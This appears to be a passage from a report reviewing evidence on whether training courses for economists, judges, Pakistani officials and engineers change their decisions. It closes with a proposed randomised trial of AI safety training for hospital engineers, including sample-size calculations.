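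Demortain (2017) objects that expertise is spread more widely than the theory implies, since international organisations employ their own experts and shape the data that others use. UNEP fits this description, as it coordinated the projects, paid for much of the early research and had officials whom Haas counts as members of the community. This makes the scientists' influence difficult to separate from their sponsor's. The plan's own institutions also have an interest in this account, so Plan Bleu's (2018) citation of Haas on the scientists' part in founding the plan is a sign of the theory's appeal but not independent support for it.

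### How MED POL differed from a vendor's course

UNEP had an interest in its plan succeeding, but it sold no measuring instruments, so a scientist in Algiers who reported bad results did not threaten its sales. The Algerian government could also treat her as its own expert, carrying out an international programme it had helped to approve. An engineer certified by the maker of a hospital's software is in a weaker position, whether she criticises the software or defends it.

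After learning the methods, the scientists also had to use them together. MED POL's laboratories had to measure real fish and sediment, submit their results and compare them with other laboratories' results, much as the AI safety institutes do when they mark the same models' answers. The comparisons revealed mistakes that would have been missed by a multiple-choice certification exam, which tests an engineer once, usually on questions whose answers the company already knows.

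Ten hospitals with the same X-ray software could copy the method. Each would run the software on a shared set of 500 images and on 500 of its own. A hospital that got a different result on the shared images would check its settings and software version. If all ten agreed on the shared images but one found many more missed cases among its own patients, that hospital would have good reason to suspect its X-ray machine or a difference in its patients. The engineers would need to keep meeting because the software and the staff would change.

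MED POL found continuing contact the hardest part to sustain. Between 1998 and 2004 it held 22 courses in nine languages for 481 people. Scientists told Frantzi and Lovett that nobody checked whether the trainees still worked in the laboratories, some of which were short of materials.

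## Economists, judges and officials: studies that measure what training changes

Researchers have followed finance ministers, American judges and Pakistani civil servants more closely than anyone followed the Mediterranean trainees, and have tried to separate what a course changed from what would have happened anyway. Many of these people could act on a lesson as soon as they returned to work. A hospital engineer usually has to persuade a director first, so an AI course would probably change less at her hospital.

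### Chile's Chicago economists

In 1956 the University of Chicago agreed to train economists from the Catholic University of Chile, with money from the American government. Roughly 100 Chileans had studied at Chicago by 1970. Many returned to teach at the Catholic University, where they modelled the economics courses on Chicago's. They favoured free prices, low tariffs and a small state, but few Chilean politicians did. Some of the economists advised the conservative candidate in the 1970 presidential election, which the socialist Salvador Allende won.

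The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973. By then a group of economists, many trained at Chicago, had written a programme known as "the Brick" for its thickness, and they gave it to the new military government. Sergio de Castro, one of the first Chileans to study at Chicago, became economy minister in 1975 and later finance minister. Average tariffs fell from roughly 100% in 1973 to about 10% in 1979.

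An evaluator who visited Chile in 1966 would have found a transformed economics department and almost no change in policy. A study that follows AI trainees for six months could similarly miss an effect. But Chile is a single case with no comparison group. The generals chose these advisers and banned the parties and unions that would have opposed them. They might have opened the economy even with other advisers, as several elected Latin American governments did later.

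### Ministers' degrees and students abroad

Chwieroth (2007), in *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets*, looked for the same pattern in a larger sample, recording the professional training of more than 150 policymakers in 29 emerging markets between 1977 and 1999. He then examined when each country removed its controls on money crossing its borders (capital account liberalisation). Countries were more likely to do this when free-market economists formed a coherent team in government, even after he allowed for other influences.

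As in the Mediterranean case, the main weakness is that presidents may appoint economists who already agree with them. Presidents may also prefer American degrees because these reassure foreign investors. Trained economists also cannot guarantee that a policy will last. Peru and Colombia both had influential free-market economists and opened their capital accounts in the early 1990s. Their policies then diverged, partly because relations between business and government differed in the two countries.

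Spilimbergo (2009), in *Democracy and Foreign Education*, used records of foreign students from the 1950s onwards and found that people who train abroad make their own countries more democratic, but only if they studied in democratic countries. The result held when he allowed for how democratic a country's neighbours and trading partners were. Governments had already been spending heavily on the assumption that foreign study promotes democracy. In an earlier version, Spilimbergo noted that Germany alone gave foreign students more than 60,000 grants a year, without systematic evidence of this effect.

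His finding matters for AI exporters because it suggests that where people train makes a difference, not just whether they study abroad. But the data cover whole countries, not individual graduates. A government that is already becoming more open may let more students go to democracies. Even if the students did cause the change, they may have learned more from newspapers and elections than from their lectures, and students on a two-week AI course would see much less of the host country's press and politics.

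### Two weeks of economics for American judges

From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to American judges in two-week courses. Companies and conservative foundations provided much of the money. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) measured how the judges' decisions changed after they attended.

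The judges who signed up may already have liked free markets, so the researchers left out judges who never attended and compared those who attended in different years, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, two judges sit on the same court. Judge Adams takes the course in 1980 and Judge Baker in 1984. The table shows the share of cases in which each votes against a government agency.

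| Judge | Before 1980 | 1981–83 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Baker | 40% | 44% | +4 points |

The estimated effect is 20 − 4 = 16 percentage points. Because the method compares only changes, a judge's long-standing dislike of regulation cannot produce this result. Subtracting Baker's change also removes the effect of anything that applied to the whole court, such as a new law. Courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so Adams is unlikely to have received an unusual set of cases after the course.

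Selection could still affect the results if some judges applied just as their views were shifting. The admissions rule made this less likely. The organisers took judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s they had more applicants than places, so later applicants had to wait for another session.

Ash and colleagues used about 200,000 appeal court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003. The table gives the first result in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the judges' opinions vary.

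| Outcome | Change after the course | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in written opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations | The effect fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up about 16 percentage points | Judges' votes had begun to shift before they attended |
| Prison sentences | Up about 6 percentage points | An earlier trend remains possible |
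| Length of sentences | Up about 20% | The estimate depends more on the method |

The early shift in votes against agencies is the most serious problem, because it would also appear if judges attended when they were already becoming more conservative. In several variants of the analysis, the early shift disappeared and the rise after the course remained, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this explanation. The effect on language disappears when the comparison includes judges who never attended.

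The sentencing results suggest that the course taught a general way of thinking. The curriculum covered little criminal law, yet the judges became harsher. Economists of the time often argued that severe punishment deters crime. Prison sentences rose by about 8 points for non-drug crimes but only about 4 for drug offences, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, wanted to legalise drugs.

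The judges did not start using more statistical language, and may have used less. They seem to have learned to reason like economists without learning how economists check their evidence. AI trainees could likewise pick up views of risk without learning how to test.

The course stayed within mainstream economics, and liberal economists taught on it. But George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that the organiser assigned the liberals topics such as supply and demand, where their politics hardly mattered. An exporter could likewise influence trainees through its choice of topics, without teaching anything false.

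The researchers also roughly estimated the programme's effect on the courts as a whole. They cautiously estimated that training raised the probability of a judge voting conservatively in an economic case by 0.05. Since 40% of judges attended, the average rise across all judges would be 0.02, a tenth of the total rise of 0.2 between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The 0.05 is imprecise, so the true share could be much larger or close to nothing. Part of any effect may also come from later contact, since the organisers mailed material to former participants and invited them to more events.

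### A book lottery for Pakistani officials

Pakistan selects about 200 high-ranking officials a year from 15,000 candidates and trains them at an academy. The academy moved its teaching online during the COVID-19 pandemic, which let Mehmood, Naseer and Chen assign econometrics training to one year's entrants by lottery for their study, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021). Half the training consisted of a book, *Mastering 'Metrics*, on how to tell whether a policy caused a result. The comparison group received a self-help book called *Mindsight*.

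The officials first said which book they wanted. Those who chose econometrics had a 60% chance of getting it, and those who chose self-help had a 15% chance of getting econometrics instead. If 100 people had chosen each book, the lottery would on average have produced these groups:

| | Wanted econometrics | Wanted self-help | Share who wanted econometrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got econometrics | 60 | 15 | 80% |
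| Got self-help | 40 | 85 | 32% |

Comparing the two rows directly would be misleading, because most of the econometrics group wanted to learn the subject. The researchers therefore compared officials who had made the same choice, since only chance determined which book each of them got.

Everyone in both groups wrote one essay summarising their group's book and another applying it to their job. Four months later they watched a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussed it. The best essay writers won shopping vouchers. Because the comparison group got as much work, attention and encouragement as the trained group, differences in the results should come from the subject.

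After the full training, the econometrics group rated the importance of quantitative evidence about 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale. They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to say they would run a randomised trial before introducing a policy. These answers could partly reflect what the officials thought their teachers wanted to hear. The officials' marks in the academy's own exams are more convincing, because the researchers did not set those exams. They scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy, with no change in teamwork.

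Six months after the book lottery, the officials had to choose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building computer labs. The researchers suggested the labs, so officials trying to please them would have chosen labs. They then showed everyone the result of a randomised trial in which treated children earned 13% more an hour as adults. Among trained officials who had expected a smaller effect, the share choosing the treatment rose from about 40% to 80%, while untrained officials hardly changed their minds.

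The exercise was realistic because similar officials faced the same choice at the time, but no school received either programme as a result. The officials were also new recruits, and the study does not follow them into their posts. In a later registration, also called *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) planned to examine whether such training increases the use of a tax policy supported by causal evidence, which would be closer to what officials do at work.

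The trial was also less sensitive than its authors suggest. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that about 200 people were enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. For two equal groups, the standard formula gives

2.8 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.40.

A figure of 0.23 would require the officials' earlier marks and backgrounds to predict about two thirds of the variation in results, which is a large share. The gains in exam marks are large enough to hold after this correction. The increase in support for randomised trials after the book and essays alone was 0.33, so it is less secure.

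### Training officials and judges in AI

The surveys of AI researchers compare people who chose what to read, but two trials in Pakistan randomly assigned AI training. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, assigned senior officials to AI workshops by lottery. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and to fund digital projects. A separate lottery exposed some officials to what the researchers call "AI fairness activism", which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and their funding for digital projects.

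This is the most direct evidence that the content of AI training can change officials' views on deployment. The same team had earlier registered a similar plan, *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), in which each of 300 officials would learn about AI's benefits, learn about its dangers or receive no training. The teacher was not a foreign exporter in either case, though an exporter could easily choose whether to emphasize benefits or dangers.

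Citizens rated officials' efforts higher after the AI workshops, especially in land disputes, and lower after the fairness material. These ratings do not show whether the AI treated people fairly, though supporters of rapid adoption could cite the lower ratings as a drawback of teaching about bias.

The second trial recorded what people did with AI at work. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for Pakistan's trial courts, and enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. One group got the assistant and six lectures on how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a third got only the general course.

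The lectures warned judges that the assistant could invent legal citations, especially in response to open-ended questions, and recommended safer tasks such as summarising documents and improving text. Judges who took these lectures logged in about 56 times on average, compared with about 10 for those who took the general course. The chat logs also showed them using the assistant more for summaries and editing and less for open-ended questions, so they had learned a norm about acceptable use and were following it without supervision.

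The judges did not follow a strict version of it. In about a fifth of their prompts, they asked the assistant to do something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning for one.

The groups are hard to compare because they trained at different times. Of the 1,197 judges assigned to the special lectures, 979 took them in 2024, while both other groups trained between February and April 2025. The fairest comparison is among the 580 judges who trained in those months, 218 of them in the special lectures and 180 and 182 in the other two groups. When Mehmood and colleagues compared each wave of trainees separately with the other groups, the main results were similar but less precise. The judges had also volunteered, and those who did not might have responded differently.

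### Ethics lessons for engineers and programmers

Short reminders about ethics have a weaker record. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, and found no difference between those participants' decisions and everyone else's.

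The result suggests that adding a page of principles to a course may not change how engineers behave. It is weaker evidence about longer teaching, because reading a code takes minutes. By the formula above, a trial of 168 people can reliably detect an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations on a single question, so it could have missed a modest change. Answers to stories may also differ from what developers do under a deadline.

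In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each build a program to predict people's mathematical ability. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' data, their pay incentives, and what they learned about bias and how to reduce it. They tested the programs on 20,000 people whose ability they knew. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Better data also made the engineers work harder, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the data's benefit.

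A hospital could therefore gain more from X-rays that represent its patients than from another lecture on fairness. Lectures and better data may also work together, since an engineer has to know about the problem before she asks for better data. However, the task was artificial, and nobody depended on the predictions.

University courses have had better results on attitudes. In *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses*, Horton and colleagues (2022) reported that ethics lessons within ordinary programming courses increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. These changes may not affect what students later do at work, where they may still skip a test if their employer is in a hurry.

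The best evidence that moral teaching can change conduct comes from officials. In *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), junior officials in Pakistan who learned about the usefulness of empathy became at least 0.4 standard deviations more altruistic. Their blood donations doubled, but only when a blood bank asked for their exact blood type. By analogy, an ethics course might do more for an engineer if a hospital then asked her to do something specific, such as check 50 X-rays from patients with HIV by Friday.

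### A trial for AI training

A health ministry and a company that trains its engineers could run a trial of this kind together:

1. The ministry invites hospitals that expect to buy AI software within 18 months. Each nominates two engineers.
2. A computer randomly divides the hospitals into two groups. Engineers in both groups attend a two-week course. One group spends three days on testing software with local patients and deciding whether to use it. The other spends those days on installation and costs.
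3. Six months later, every engineer takes a practical test with 500 diagnosed images, the patients' details and an X-ray program that has a planted fault, such as missing most tuberculosis in HIV-positive patients. She decides what to test and whether to recommend the program.
4. After 18 months, researchers check purchasing and test records to find out whether each hospital tested its new AI on local patients before relying on it.

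Assessors who do not know which course an engineer took should mark the practical test, and no hospital should use the faulty program on patients. Once the researchers have the records, the ministry can offer the other group the three days it missed.

Randomising whole hospitals keeps the two groups apart. Giving both groups a course, but including safety lessons in only one group's course, separates the effect of those lessons from the effect of spending two weeks away with other engineers. The self-help book served the same purpose in the Pakistan study.

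The number of engineers depends on how much the lessons change. Suppose 35% of engineers would find the fault without them and 50% would with them. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs

7.85 × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167 engineers.

Two adjustments raise this number. Two engineers from the same hospital tend to act alike, so the second adds less information than the first. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, the trial needs 1.3 times as many people. If a fifth leave before the practical test, the researchers must also divide the number by 0.8.

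| Assumption | Engineers per group |
|---|---|
| Engineers' results are independent and everyone stays | 167 |
| Engineers at the same hospital tend to act alike | 217 |
| One in five leaves before the test | 272 |

The trial would therefore need 544 engineers from 272 hospitals, less than 2% of the 30,000 Malaysians whom Huawei has promised to train in AI. If a fifth of the engineers skipped the safety lessons but still took the test, the expected difference would shrink from 15 points to 12, and the trial would need over 50% more engineers.

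Changes in what hospitals do are harder to detect. Suppose only 60% of the hospitals buy any AI within 18 months, and the lessons raise the share of those buyers that test new AI on local patients from 20% to 30%. The researchers would then need about 485 hospitals in each group, or 970 in total. With 272 hospitals, they could reliably detect only a rise from 20% to about 40%. Few countries have 970 suitable hospitals, so several countries would have to take part, with a separate lottery in each.

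A lottery between two exporters' courses would need more engineers, because both courses would teach some testing and the difference in results would probably be smaller. If 40% of one group and 50% of the other found the fault, the study would need 626 engineers from 313 hospitals for each course, under the same assumptions. The researchers should also ask every engineer to explain her recommendation in writing, because a count of rejections would not show the reasons for them. One engineer might reject the X-ray program because it missed tuberculosis in HIV-positive patients, and another because it sent records to a foreign server.
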